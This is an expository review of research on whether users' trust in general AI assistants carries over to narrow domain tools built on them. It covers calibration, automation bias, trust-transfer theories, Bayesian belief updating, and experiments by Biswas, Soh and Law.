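# Do users carry trust from a general AI assistant over to narrow tools built on it?

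## What a narrow assistant is, and what it means to trust one well

A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot that a company offers for any task. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A narrow assistant serves one domain or institution, for example by answering questions about drug doses, case law or a university's enrolment rules. Many narrow assistants also run on a general model, sometimes the same one used by an assistant their users already know. The model a product runs on is called its base model.

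A narrow assistant can be more or less accurate than the general assistant, and users can seldom tell which before they start. They do have experience with chatbots and some sense of how often those are wrong. When trust in one system affects a person's starting trust in another, researchers call it carry-over, trust transfer or spillover. This does little harm when the two systems are about equally accurate. When their accuracy differs, a user who relies on past experience will trust the new tool too much or too little.

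### Four ways to build one

Developers have four main ways of making a narrow assistant out of a general model, and they often combine them.

The cheapest way to make a narrow assistant is to write instructions for a general model. Before each conversation, the developer gives the model a text, usually hidden from the user, that assigns it a role, limits it to certain topics and sets the form of its answers. This doesn't change the model's stored knowledge, so just telling it "you are an experienced tax lawyer" doesn't teach it any tax law. Instructions can still improve accuracy, for instance by making the model ask for a patient's age before it gives a dose, or reduce it, as when a two-sentence limit cuts off an important exception.

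Document retrieval does bring in new knowledge. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Developers choose documents such as clinical guidelines, split them into passages and turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too, finds the passages with the nearest vectors and gives them to the model along with the question. The tool can then use a guideline published last month without new training, and the user gets a source to check.

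Retrieval can go wrong at several points. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts judge 800 answers to 200 medical questions, half of the answers with retrieval and half without. On average, only 22% of the 16 passages that the software fetched for each question were relevant. GPT-4o used 49% of the relevant passages and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B used 28%, and fewer than half of the passages that either model used were relevant. With retrieval, factual accuracy fell by up to 6% compared with the same model without it. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the question before the search together improved results by up to 12% on the harder test sets. Both models are old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, but a better model can only partly make up for a search that fetches the wrong documents.

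Fine-tuning changes the model most deeply. The developer trains the model further on domain texts or examples of good answers, which alters its internal weights. This can improve answers to questions like those in the new examples and weaken the model on matters the examples leave out. It also ties the tool to one version of the base model. If the general assistant moves to a newer model and the tool does not, the assistant may become better than the tool even in the tool's own specialty.

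A narrow assistant can also differ from a general one in its interface. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot at a German university that runs on a commercial model and differs from ChatGPT mainly in what users see. It carries the university's logo and colours, and it warns about false information only on the login page, while ChatGPT always shows a warning under the prompt box. Such changes don't affect the model's accuracy, but they may well affect how closely users check the answers. Other interface changes do affect accuracy. A form that requires the patient's weight gives the model a detail that a hurried user would leave out, and an interface that drops the earlier part of a conversation loses such details.

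Users see only the interface, so they can't tell which of the other three methods the developer used, or how well those methods worked, unless someone tests the finished tool.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trusting a tool from using it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting, checking or rejecting the tool's answer. The review places intention between trust and reliance, and many things can keep one from leading to the other, as when an operator trusts a machine but lacks the time to switch it on.

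People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe a client who does not trust a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is best. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise studies, some of them with co-authors at companies that sell such tools, for treating a high rate of accepted code as trust. They point out that many programmers use AI assistants despite doubting their accuracy.

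Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe operators in some paper mills who refused to use automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

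### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits a system, including calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between trust and the system's actual capability. If a tool gives 80 right answers in 100, a user who expects 80 is well calibrated, and one who expects 95 overtrusts it. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who uses tools that range from 60% to 95% accuracy, but expects 85% to 90% from all of them, has poor resolution, even if that expectation is right for one or two.

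Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. Suppose a legal assistant summarises contracts correctly 95% of the time and names the right precedent 70% of the time. A lawyer with high functional specificity trusts the summaries more than the precedents, while a lawyer with low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole product. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust changes as capability changes over time or from one situation to another. It matters for narrow assistants because a developer can replace the base model overnight, and a document store goes out of date without any visible sign.

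Lee and See meant specificity to describe trust in the functions and modes of a single automated system, but the idea extends easily to a family of chatbots that look alike. A user who thinks of them all as "AI" has trust of very low specificity, so the narrow tool's own accuracy has little effect on how much the user trusts it. Some carry-over is reasonable when two products share a base model, but how much is a question for formal models of trust.

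### Automation bias

People with sensible beliefs about a tool can still make mistakes when using it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when available evidence contradicts the advice. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight tasks and similar decisions, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contrary signs. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Language models can lead to both. They produce hallucinations, plausible statements that are false or that their sources do not support. A lawyer who files an invented precedent makes an error of commission, while a pharmacist who overlooks a dangerous pair of drugs because the assistant's answer left it out makes an error of omission.

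In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and these students missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 among students without the aid. On six other events the aid gave a wrong directive, and the students followed an average of 3.92. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for those without it. An aid can improve performance overall and still cause errors that people would not have made without it.

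The effect extends beyond students and cockpits. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports that experts as well as beginners can become lax in monitoring automation, and that simple practice does not prevent this. It is unclear whether chatbots make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the plausible concern that fluent, confident language encourages automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

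### Where starting trust comes from

A person who opens a narrow assistant for the first time has no record of its answers to judge it by. Lee and See trace initial trust to past experience in similar situations, to reputation and to formal roles. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. This suggests three sources of initial trust in a narrow assistant, which an investigator has to tell apart.

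The obvious source of trust in a narrow tool is experience with the general assistant. After months of good or bad answers from ChatGPT, users expect the same from whatever looks like it. A second source is the specialist label, a name or description that presents the tool as made for one domain. It works more like an engineer's title, except that no licensing board regulates the use of the word "clinical" on a chatbot. A third is the institution that offers the tool. Hannig and colleagues reason that a university's logo suggests a benevolent provider with little financial motive, and that users may take the branding as a sign of official approval. Each source carries some information, since a hospital that has tested its assistant deserves part of the trust it gets, but users cannot determine the tool's accuracy from any of them.

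In the field, experience with a general assistant, the narrow tool's label and the institution behind it are usually present together. A nurse who relies on the hospital's "clinical assistant" may do so because of experience with ChatGPT, the word "clinical" or trust in the hospital. But these explanations lead to different predictions. If reliance comes from experience, it should vary for the same tool with each user's history with the general assistant. If it comes from the label, renaming an unchanged tool should be enough to shift it. If it comes from the institution, the people who think best of the institution should show the largest difference between its tool and a commercial one, which is what Hannig and colleagues expected at the German university.

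### What an old habit costs, and how to measure it

Suppose a user's general assistant is right 95 times in 100, and the user has come to accept 95 of every 100 answers. The user then moves to a narrow tool that is right 80 times in 100 and keeps accepting answers at the same rate, unable to tell which are right. The user accepts 95% of the 80 right answers, which is 76, and 95% of the 20 wrong ones, which is 19. The table compares this with two other ways of treating the same 100 answers.

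| What the user does | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95, regardless of quality | 76 | 4 | 19 |
| Accepts 80, regardless of quality | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| Accepts 80, all of them right | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Matching the acceptance rate to a tool's accuracy does little for a user who cannot tell good answers from bad. If the tool is 80% accurate and the user accepts 95 of every 100 answers, lowering that to 80 avoids three errors but rejects twelve more right answers. A user who learned to accept 80% of a mediocre assistant's answers, and does the same with a tool that is 95% accurate, rejects 19 right answers in every 100.

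Accepting everything a tool says is sometimes reasonable. Schemmer and colleagues note that when a person can't detect any pattern in a system's errors, they perform best by always following the system if it is better than they are on average, and never following it if it is worse. A layperson who would get half the questions right alone does better by accepting every answer from the tool that gets 80% right. But the user in the example can also go back to the general assistant.

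To measure how well people sort good advice from bad, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because there nobody can say whose judgement prevailed, and compute two ratios from the rest:

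- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the user was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the user switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the user was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the user kept the first answer.

Schemmer's two measures run from 0 to 1, and a user with perfect judgement would score 1 on each. An older, simpler method counts a wrong final answer as over-reliance even when the user and the system were both wrong and the advice changed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older view and ten used Schemmer's.

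Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews, with advice that was right in half the cases shown. People who saw only the advice switched to it in 29.59% of the cases where they should have, and resisted wrong advice in 71.87%. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 55.50% to 53.94%. When the software also highlighted the words that led to its verdict, switching to correct advice rose to 38.87%, while resistance to wrong advice hardly changed. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more willing to take correct advice but less able to resist wrong advice. A researcher who recorded only one of these ratios would have judged the design a success or a failure depending on which one it was.

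Schemmer and colleagues concede that the method may reduce over-reliance below what ordinary use would show, because answering first may anchor people to their own view. The method also doesn't suit the many cases in which people ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

### Why a questionnaire is not enough

Asking people how much they trust a tool is far easier, but Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, criticize researchers for depending too often on a few popular rating scales, or on home-made ones that nobody has validated. Even a sound scale measures only trust, while calibration compares trust with accuracy. A score of 5 out of 7 for "I think I can trust the AI" corresponds to no particular accuracy, so it might be too high for one tool and too low for another. A researcher also needs the tool's measured accuracy on the same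 tasks, and preferably a statement of trust in the same units, such as the share of answers the user expects to be right.

Even then, people's stated beliefs about an aid may not match how they use it. Skitka's students underrated their aid, estimating that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were, yet they followed most of its wrong directives in the simulator. Students who estimated more bad directives did make fewer errors of commission (a correlation of −0.44), but these estimates were a weak guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a link of similar strength, with people's own account of their reliance explaining about 18% of the variation in how far they followed the AI's advice.

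A higher trust score isn't necessarily good either. In the hotel-review experiment, people with more trust in the system switched more often to correct advice but resisted wrong advice less, though both effects were small. So when a survey finds more trust in a narrow assistant than in a general one, the difference could equally reflect a better tool or better branding. Hannig and colleagues therefore tested the university's chatbot and ChatGPT on benchmark questions alongside their survey.

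## How trust could pass from one system to another, and how much should

Long before chatbots existed, researchers studied why people buy from a shop they have never heard of, or like a new product because they like an old one from the same company. Their theories of how trust passes from one thing to another apply fairly well to narrow assistants, but they mostly concern goodwill or liking. The user of a narrow assistant also needs to know how often its answers are right.

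### A link to something already trusted

In *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites*, Stewart (1999) explained trust transfer with Fritz Heider's balance theory (1958), which holds that people feel uneasy when their attitudes to connected things clash. Suppose a shopper trusts a computer magazine whose website links to an unknown shop. Stewart expected the link to make the two organisations look connected, so that the shopper would avoid a clash by trusting the shop too. A single link should work better than one in a list of a hundred, because people assume that members of a small group have more in common.

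In *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (2003), Stewart reports an experiment on how trust passes between websites. A link from one site to another made people more likely to see the two organisations as similar and as business partners, and both perceptions raised trust in the linked site. A picture of a building, which suggested that the company also had a physical shop, raised people's stated intention to buy.

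A narrow assistant has such a link when its login page names the base model or its chat window looks like ChatGPT's. The theory predicts that the user's opinion of the general assistant will then affect trust in the tool, and that hiding the base model will weaken the effect. The theory also predicts that distrust will transfer in the same way. Stewart cites a study of taxi drivers who distrusted passengers associated with a distrusted neighbourhood, even when those passengers were somewhere else. Similarly, someone whom ChatGPT has misled would be wary of a tool that names the same model.

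Stewart also suggested that some kinds of trust transfer less easily. If a customer trusts a company because it would lose too much by cheating, that reasoning may not apply to the company's partners. Trust in accuracy has a similar limit, since a model that drafts good emails may still get drug doses wrong.

Marketing research adds fit between products as a condition. Aaker and Keller found in 1990 that consumers liked a brand extension, a new kind of product sold under a familiar name, more when they thought highly of the original brand and also saw a fit between the two kinds of product. Fit can mean that people use the products together, that one can replace the other, or that both take the same skills to make. Consumers also rated extensions higher when they did not seem too easy to make. Results varied in later replications.

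These findings suggest that when a company sells a narrow tool under the name of its general assistant, the assistant's good reputation will help a tool that summarises contracts more than one that reads X-rays, because a chatbot is known for its skill with text. A tool that looks like the free chatbot with a hospital's logo may get little credit, because it seems easy to make. Aaker and Keller also found that details about the new product counteracted bad associations better than reminders of the original brand's strengths did. A developer whose users distrust the base model would therefore do better to describe the tool's documents and tests than to advertise the model. But the studies measured how much people liked a product, and someone can like a tool without expecting it to be right.

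### Visible cues and specialist titles

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, treat a brand as one cue among many. In their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, nobody can observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues such as the look of the interface, accuracy figures in a manual, a company logo or the answers themselves. A cue can support a correct judgement only if it is relevant, meaning that it varies with the quality being judged, and available to the user. The user then has to notice it and give it the right weight.

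For a narrow assistant, the most relevant cue would be its accuracy on its own tasks, but developers may not publish that figure, or may put it behind a link that few users open. People who have used ChatGPT can draw on that experience, but its relevance depends on things they can't see, such as whether the tool runs on the same model and what the developer added. Schlicker and colleagues also cite research in which laypeople gave a few experiences of their own more weight than large-scale test results. If their model is right, carry-over should be strong when a tool comes without visible test results, and weaker when users see such results and understand them.

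People also take cues from each other. The model separates primary cues, which come from the system itself, from secondary cues, which come from someone else's judgement of it, such as a certificate or a colleague's recommendation. Secondary cues save work, but they reflect the standards of whoever made the judgement. A hospital's managers may approve an assistant because it protects patient data and saves money, and a nurse may take their approval as a sign that its drug advice is sound. Even people who care only about accuracy can have different standards. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, a novice trusts a diagnostic system that is 85% accurate because it does better than the novice would alone, while an expert wants 95%.

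The model is hard to refute because it can accommodate almost any result. If trust carries over, the explanation is that users gave the cue a lot of weight, and if it does not, that they missed or discounted the cue. Hannig and colleagues used the model to derive their predictions about the university chatbot, but say they did not test the mechanism experimentally. Liao and Sundar (2022) proposed a similar account in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* and also asked how to protect users from deceptive cues. Such cues are a problem for narrow assistants because a careless developer can copy the look of a careful developer's product.

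A specialist label can give users a separate reason to trust a tool. Someone who needs a heart operation prefers a heart surgeon to a general practitioner. People have limited time to learn, so a person who has spent years on one subject usually knows it better than a generalist does. Users who reason the same way about software will expect a "legal assistant" to be better than a general chatbot at law, and perhaps worse at everything else. This reasoning is weaker for language models, because the only thing that makes a tool a "legal assistant" may be the instructions given to a general model. The label is still informative if the tools that carry it are better on average. Experiments that change only the label can show how strongly people respond to it.

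The theories make different predictions about a nurse who has often caught ChatGPT in errors and now opens a "clinical assistant" whose login page names the same base model. Stewart's theory predicts wariness, because the name connects the tool to something the nurse distrusts. The specialist idea predicts more trust than the nurse has in ChatGPT. In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, the nurse's trust depends on whether she or he notices the base model's name or the word "clinical", and how much weight she or he gives each. If the login page did not name the base model, Stewart's theory would no longer predict wariness, but the specialist prediction would stay the same. An experimenter could therefore test these two theories by varying the "clinical" label and the disclosure of the base model separately.

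### Is zero carry-over the rational starting point?

These theories describe how people form trust, but not how much of it should carry over. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) run an experiment with one AI system that performs three unrelated tasks, and treat no carryover as the rational benchmark. They reason that a system's accuracy can vary from task to task, so a rational user should start afresh with each one. On this view, any effect of the previous task on a user's starting belief about the next is a bias.

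The best argument for carrying over no trust is that people are poor judges of which abilities go together in a language model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it do arithmetic may conclude that it is good at mathematics and use it for all three. A weaker model that can do only arithmetic would cause fewer errors, as long as the user recognised its limits. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found in laboratory experiments that people judge an AI by how hard its tasks are for humans. They treat a failure on an easy task as strong evidence that the system is bad in general, even though it may not be. Users who can't tell what their experience with an assistant implies about a tool built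 on it might do better to ignore that experience.

However, accuracy can vary between tasks and still be correlated. A student's marks in physics and mathematics differ, but a good mark in one is evidence of a good mark in the other. Tools that run on the same base model share its knowledge and weaknesses. If the general assistant tends to misread tables or invent citations, a legal tool on the same model may well do so too, unless its developer has corrected the fault. A user who judges a new tool afresh also needs an initial expectation, and experience with similar tools is an obvious source.

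Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence, does not require users to reset their trust either. Vafa and colleagues point out that a person with joint beliefs about two questions can use the rule to generalise from one to the other. Carrying over no trust is then correct only if the person has reason to think the two questions are unrelated.

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) built a model of this kind for robots. It represents each task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together. When the robot succeeds at a task, the model uses Bayes' rule to raise trust in that task and, by an amount that shrinks with distance, in other tasks. The researchers also had 32 people watch a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. Trust changed most for tasks like those people had watched, and somewhat for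 tasks of a different kind. Success at a hard task raised trust in easier ones more than success at an easy task raised trust in harder ones.

Biswas et al. and Soh et al. both use the word "rational", but for opposite predictions, because they make different assumptions about how tasks are related. Soh et al. fitted their model to people's own trust ratings, so it describes someone who reasons consistently from their own sense of how similar tasks are. If that sense is mistaken, the resulting trust can be too.

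Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimate the scores of either an AI or another person. The AI and the other people were about equally accurate on each topic, but participants expected the AI's scores to be much more alike across topics than a person's, even after seeing the real scores. The researchers picked a model for each topic to match the human scores, so the study can't show how similar a single model's abilities are across topics. But it suggests that people credit an AI with something like one general ability, which would lead them to carry too much trust between unlike tools.

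People do not generalise from everything they see, though. In Vafa and colleagues' survey, learning how a model had answered one question usually did not change people's expectations for another, random question. This is consistent with Kelly's result, because a single answer is much weaker evidence than a score on a whole set of questions.

Some carry-over of trust seems warranted when a narrow tool shares a base model with an assistant the user knows. The right amount depends on how well the assistant's accuracy predicts the tool's.

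### What a good record is worth

Suppose that general assistants and narrow tools both average 75% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of each fall between 65% and 85%. Suppose also that the correlation between a general assistant's accuracy and that of a narrow tool built on the same model is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the user's general assistant is right 95% of the time, the best estimate for the narrow tool is the average plus half of the assistant's 20-point lead:

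75 + 0.5 × (95 − 75) = 85

Users who expect the narrow tool to be right 95% of the time carry over twice as much of the general assistant's lead as the evidence supports, but those who reset to 75% ignore useful evidence. The same reasoning applies to bad experience, so if the general assistant is right 60% of the time, users have reason to expect 67.5% from the narrow tool.

The estimate of 85% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 8.7 points. If accuracy follows a bell curve, only about one in eight such tools would reach 95%, and about as many would fall below 75%.

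The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.5. The user should expect 79% if the correlation is 0.2 and 91% if it is 0.8. The correlation should be close to 1 for a tool that differs from the general assistant only in its branding, provided the user asks both the same kinds of question. It should be much lower for a tool with a poor document search, or for one that answers questions unlike any the user has asked the general assistant.

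The calculation also assumes that the user knows the general assistant's accuracy. If the 95% comes from 19 right answers out of only 20 checked, part of the good record may be luck. With the same average and spread, the best estimate is then about 86% for the general assistant and about 80% for the narrow tool.

### How fast experience can correct a wrong start

A wrong starting belief matters less if experience soon corrects it. Biswas and colleagues measure learning against the Beta-binomial rule, which treats a starting belief as a record of imaginary past cases. A user who expects 95% accuracy, with the weight of 20 past cases, reasons as if the tool had already given 19 right answers and one wrong one. Each answer the user checks adds a case to this record, and the new belief is the share of right answers in the total. After each one, the belief changes by

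(outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

Here the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n₀ is the weight of the starting belief, and t is the number of outcomes seen so far, including the latest. A wrong first answer lowers the user's belief from 95% to 90.5%, while a right one raises it only to 95.2%.

MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, an article about the survey by Vafa and colleagues, reports that people were more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one. Someone who expects a tool to be right nearly every time should learn more from an error than from another success, so this finding need not mean that people overreact to errors.

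Biswas and colleagues find n₀ by asking people what they would believe after one more right answer and after one more wrong one. The gap between the two replies should equal 1/(n₀ + 1), so a person whose n₀ is 20 would give replies about 4.8 percentage points apart. A larger gap means the person holds the starting belief less firmly.

Now suppose the narrow tool is actually right 70% of the time. After 10 checked answers, the record contains on average 19 + 7 = 26 right answers out of 30, and the user's belief has fallen to about 87%. After 50, the record contains 54 out of 70, and the belief is about 77%. Real people learn more slowly. Participants in the Biswas experiment moved their beliefs only about half as far as the rule requires. A user who takes half of each step from their own current belief is still near 90% after 10 answers and 83% after 50. Biswas and colleagues instead compute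 the steps from an ideal learner's belief, and half of those steps would leave the user at about 91% and 86%.

The table also includes a user who starts from the 85% estimate justified in the earlier example. Given its uncertainty, that estimate carries the weight of about 16 past cases.

| User of a tool that is 70% accurate | Starting belief | After 10 answers | After 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
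| Carries over all 95%, takes full steps | 95% | 87% | 77% |
| Carries over all 95%, takes half steps | 95% | 90% | 83% |
| Starts from the justified 85%, takes full steps | 85% | 79% | 74% |
| Carries over all 95%, gets no feedback | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A better starting belief helps most in the early weeks, when the user has checked few answers. Suppose a lawyer would go back to searching by hand once they expected only 80% accuracy. If they start out expecting 95%, they reach that point after an average of 30 checked answers with full steps and more than 100 with half steps. If they start at 85%, they reach it after 8 answers with full steps.

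The rule assumes that the tool's accuracy stays the same. As the record grows, each new outcome changes the belief less, and after 50 answers no single outcome can move it by more than about 1.4 points. If the developer then replaces the base model, a user who follows the rule will adapt slowly, because the rule weights answers from the old and new models equally.

Learning also requires feedback. If the user never finds out whether an answer was right, there is no outcome to put into the formula, so the belief stays at 95% and the ideal learner does no better than the slow one. A user who counts every fluent answer as right does worse still, and would reach about 97% after 10 answers from a tool that is wrong three times in ten. Many users of narrow assistants are at risk of this, because people often consult a medical or legal tool when they can't judge the answer themselves. *The Scaling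 Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people often infer what an AI can do from a few interactions, and that nobody can fully eliminate the resulting misperceptions.

In the study by Kelly and colleagues, a third of the participants never saw any real scores. In this group, participants who judged an AI on sets of 12 questions rated it 3.0 points above themselves on average, while those who judged another person rated that person 0.8 points above themselves. The other participants saw the real scores after every set and made most of their adjustments within the first four to six sets. Yet even after 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than people who had scored about the same.

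Feedback at work is usually less complete than this, and some errors are easier to discover than others. A lawyer who cites an invented case may hear about it from the judge, but may never learn of a real case that the tool failed to mention.

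## Experiments in which people move from one task or system to the next

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people used one assistant for three tasks in a row, and its accuracy varied by task. They were in a similar position to someone who has used ChatGPT to write emails and then opens a legal tool built on the same model.

### One assistant, three tasks

The researchers recruited 240 US adults through Prolific, a paid-study website. Participants did 10 rounds each of three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatically correct, planning one-day trips and answering everyday-knowledge questions about pictures. The order varied so that each task came first, second and third equally often. The simulated assistant gave prepared answers, which were right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds. Its grammar accuracy was oddly low, since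 random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right.

Before each task, participants stated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next answer right. In every round they chose to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then stated their belief again. Participants' last belief in one task predicted their first belief in the next. Biswas and colleagues expected no such link if people started afresh with each task. People whose last belief was 10 points higher started the next task about 3 points higher, or 4.3 points higher in a simpler regression.

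Within each task, participants updated 52% as far as the Beta-binomial model predicts in the 3,430 rounds that passed the strictest quality check, and 47% to 49% as far under looser checks that kept more of the data. People may learn somewhat faster than this, because the researchers calculated the model's prediction from participants' replies to two hypothetical questions. Random error in those replies pulls the regression estimate towards zero.

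### How much of the link is carry-over

The 3-point figure does not by itself show that experience with one task changed expectations for the next, because the researchers did not assign people's beliefs. A person who is optimistic about AI in general will probably give high numbers at the end of one task and at the start of another, even if nothing carries over.

Such differences between people were large in this experiment. Each additional point on a five-point questionnaire about the tendency to trust automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. Yet when Biswas and colleagues checked whether individual differences explained the carry-over, they adjusted for knowledge of AI and enjoyment of thinking but not for this tendency.

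A stricter check, reported in the appendix but not discussed in the main text, compares each person only with themselves, which removes the effect of any stable optimism. The link shrinks to 0.4 points for every 10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Carry-over may still exist, because the method underestimates it when each person makes only two transitions. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to end it high as well. Their starting belief on the third task then looks low compared with the second, so a high final belief seems to lead to a fall.

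Better evidence comes from the order of the tasks, which the researchers assigned at random. It was therefore random whether a person came to the travel task from an assistant that had been right 30% or 90% of the time. In another appendix model, each 10 points of real accuracy in the previous task raised people's starting belief in the next task by 0.9 points, so the difference between 30% and 90% comes to about 5 points.

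| What the analysis compares | Predictor | Change in next starting belief per 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, main model | Last belief in the previous task | 3.0 |
| All participants, simpler regression | Last belief in the previous task | 4.3 |
| Each participant with themselves | Last belief in the previous task | 0.4 (not significant) |
| All participants | Real accuracy in the previous task | 0.9 |
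| Participants with the same last belief | Real accuracy in the previous task | 0.2 (not significant) |

Biswas and colleagues emphasize the last row and conclude that real accuracy had no independent influence once they accounted for beliefs. This does not show that people ignored how well the assistant had done, because we would expect the same result if accuracy works through beliefs. Similarly, studying improves exam marks by adding to a student's knowledge, so hours of study will seem not to matter among students with equal knowledge.

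The randomised comparison also gives a rough lower limit on how much trust carries over. People learned slowly, so the beliefs of those who used the 90% accurate assistant and those who used the 30% accurate one almost certainly differed by less than 60 points. If accuracy affected the next task only through belief, then at least 0.9 points of every 10-point difference in belief must have carried over, and probably more.

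A remaining weakness is that each accuracy level was tied to one task. Everyone who saw the assistant perform at 90% accuracy saw it answer questions about pictures, a skill that may have impressed them whatever its success rate. Biswas and colleagues argue that shuffling the levels across people would have prevented them from following one person through several levels. But an experimenter could give every participant all three levels and randomly assign each level to a task.

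Together, the analyses suggest some carry-over, though probably less than the headline 3 points in 10. Its effect on reliance was even smaller. When belief was 10 points higher, the odds that a person would let the assistant answer were about 20% higher. At that rate, the 5-point difference between coming from the worst task and coming from the best would raise those odds by about 10%, for example from a 50% chance to 52%. People who were more confident in their own ability handed fewer rounds to the assistant.

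The same 5 points could matter more to a user who, unlike these participants, rarely finds out whether an answer was right.

### Similar tasks and new surroundings

Biswas and colleagues chose three dissimilar tasks, whereas Soh and colleagues varied how similar the tasks were. Soh's 32 participants first sorted a robot's tasks by kind and difficulty. In the household version, for example, the robot either picked up objects or navigated a room. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three of the tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and then rated the three again.

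After the household demonstrations, trust in an unseen task of the same kind differed from trust in the watched task by 0.28 points on average. For a task of the other kind, the difference was 1.78 points. Scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the robot correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the watched ones, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of another kind. A survey that asks people how much they trust "AI" may be an equally poor guide to how much they would trust a tool for an unfamiliar domain.

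The evidence that trust also changed in tasks of the other kind is weaker. Soh and colleagues measure the size of each change but ignore its direction, so a rise of one point and a fall of one point both count as one. People rarely give exactly the same rating twice, and that random variation alone would produce an average above zero. The finding that trust changed more in similar tasks does not have this problem.

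In *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024) report three studies that mostly found no carry-over of trust. In the first, 26 people in virtual reality worked with a robot that repaired damaged tubes on a spaceship. They then moved to a virtual warehouse and rated the same robot on ten new tasks, such as stacking boxes. Another 25 people saw only the warehouse. The two groups' typical trust ratings were almost the same, 3.40 and 3.30 out of 5.

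The ratings differed clearly only for fixing broken equipment, where people who had been on the spaceship gave a typical rating of 3.5 and the others gave 2. The robot's welding tool came out of its body when it repaired a tube, and people who met the robot in the warehouse could not see the tool. They may not have known that the robot could weld.

For the second study, Law and colleagues added 29 people whose robot made mistakes during the spaceship training. It misheard a tube's name, denied that a broken tube was broken, got its welder stuck and announced a repair it had already finished. Their trust in the robot in the warehouse was still 3.35. They even trusted it with broken equipment more than people who had never seen it work did.

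Trust may still carry over despite these results, because with about 25 people in each group, the studies could reliably detect only large effects. If starting beliefs in the Biswas experiment had a standard deviation of 20 points, its 5-point effect would be a quarter of a standard deviation, which a study with about 25 people per group would detect about one time in seven. The faulty robot's errors were also mild, since it soon recovered from each.

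In the third study, 52 people online watched the robot do one warehouse task, rated their trust in it for another, and said how similar the two tasks were. Overall, similarity did not predict trust. Trust rose with similarity for 12 people, fell with it for 23, and was unrelated to it for 17. Law and colleagues conclude that carry-over depends on the individual. But each person rated only four pairs of tasks, and a correlation based on four points varies so much by chance that a mixture like this would appear even if everyone reasoned the same way.

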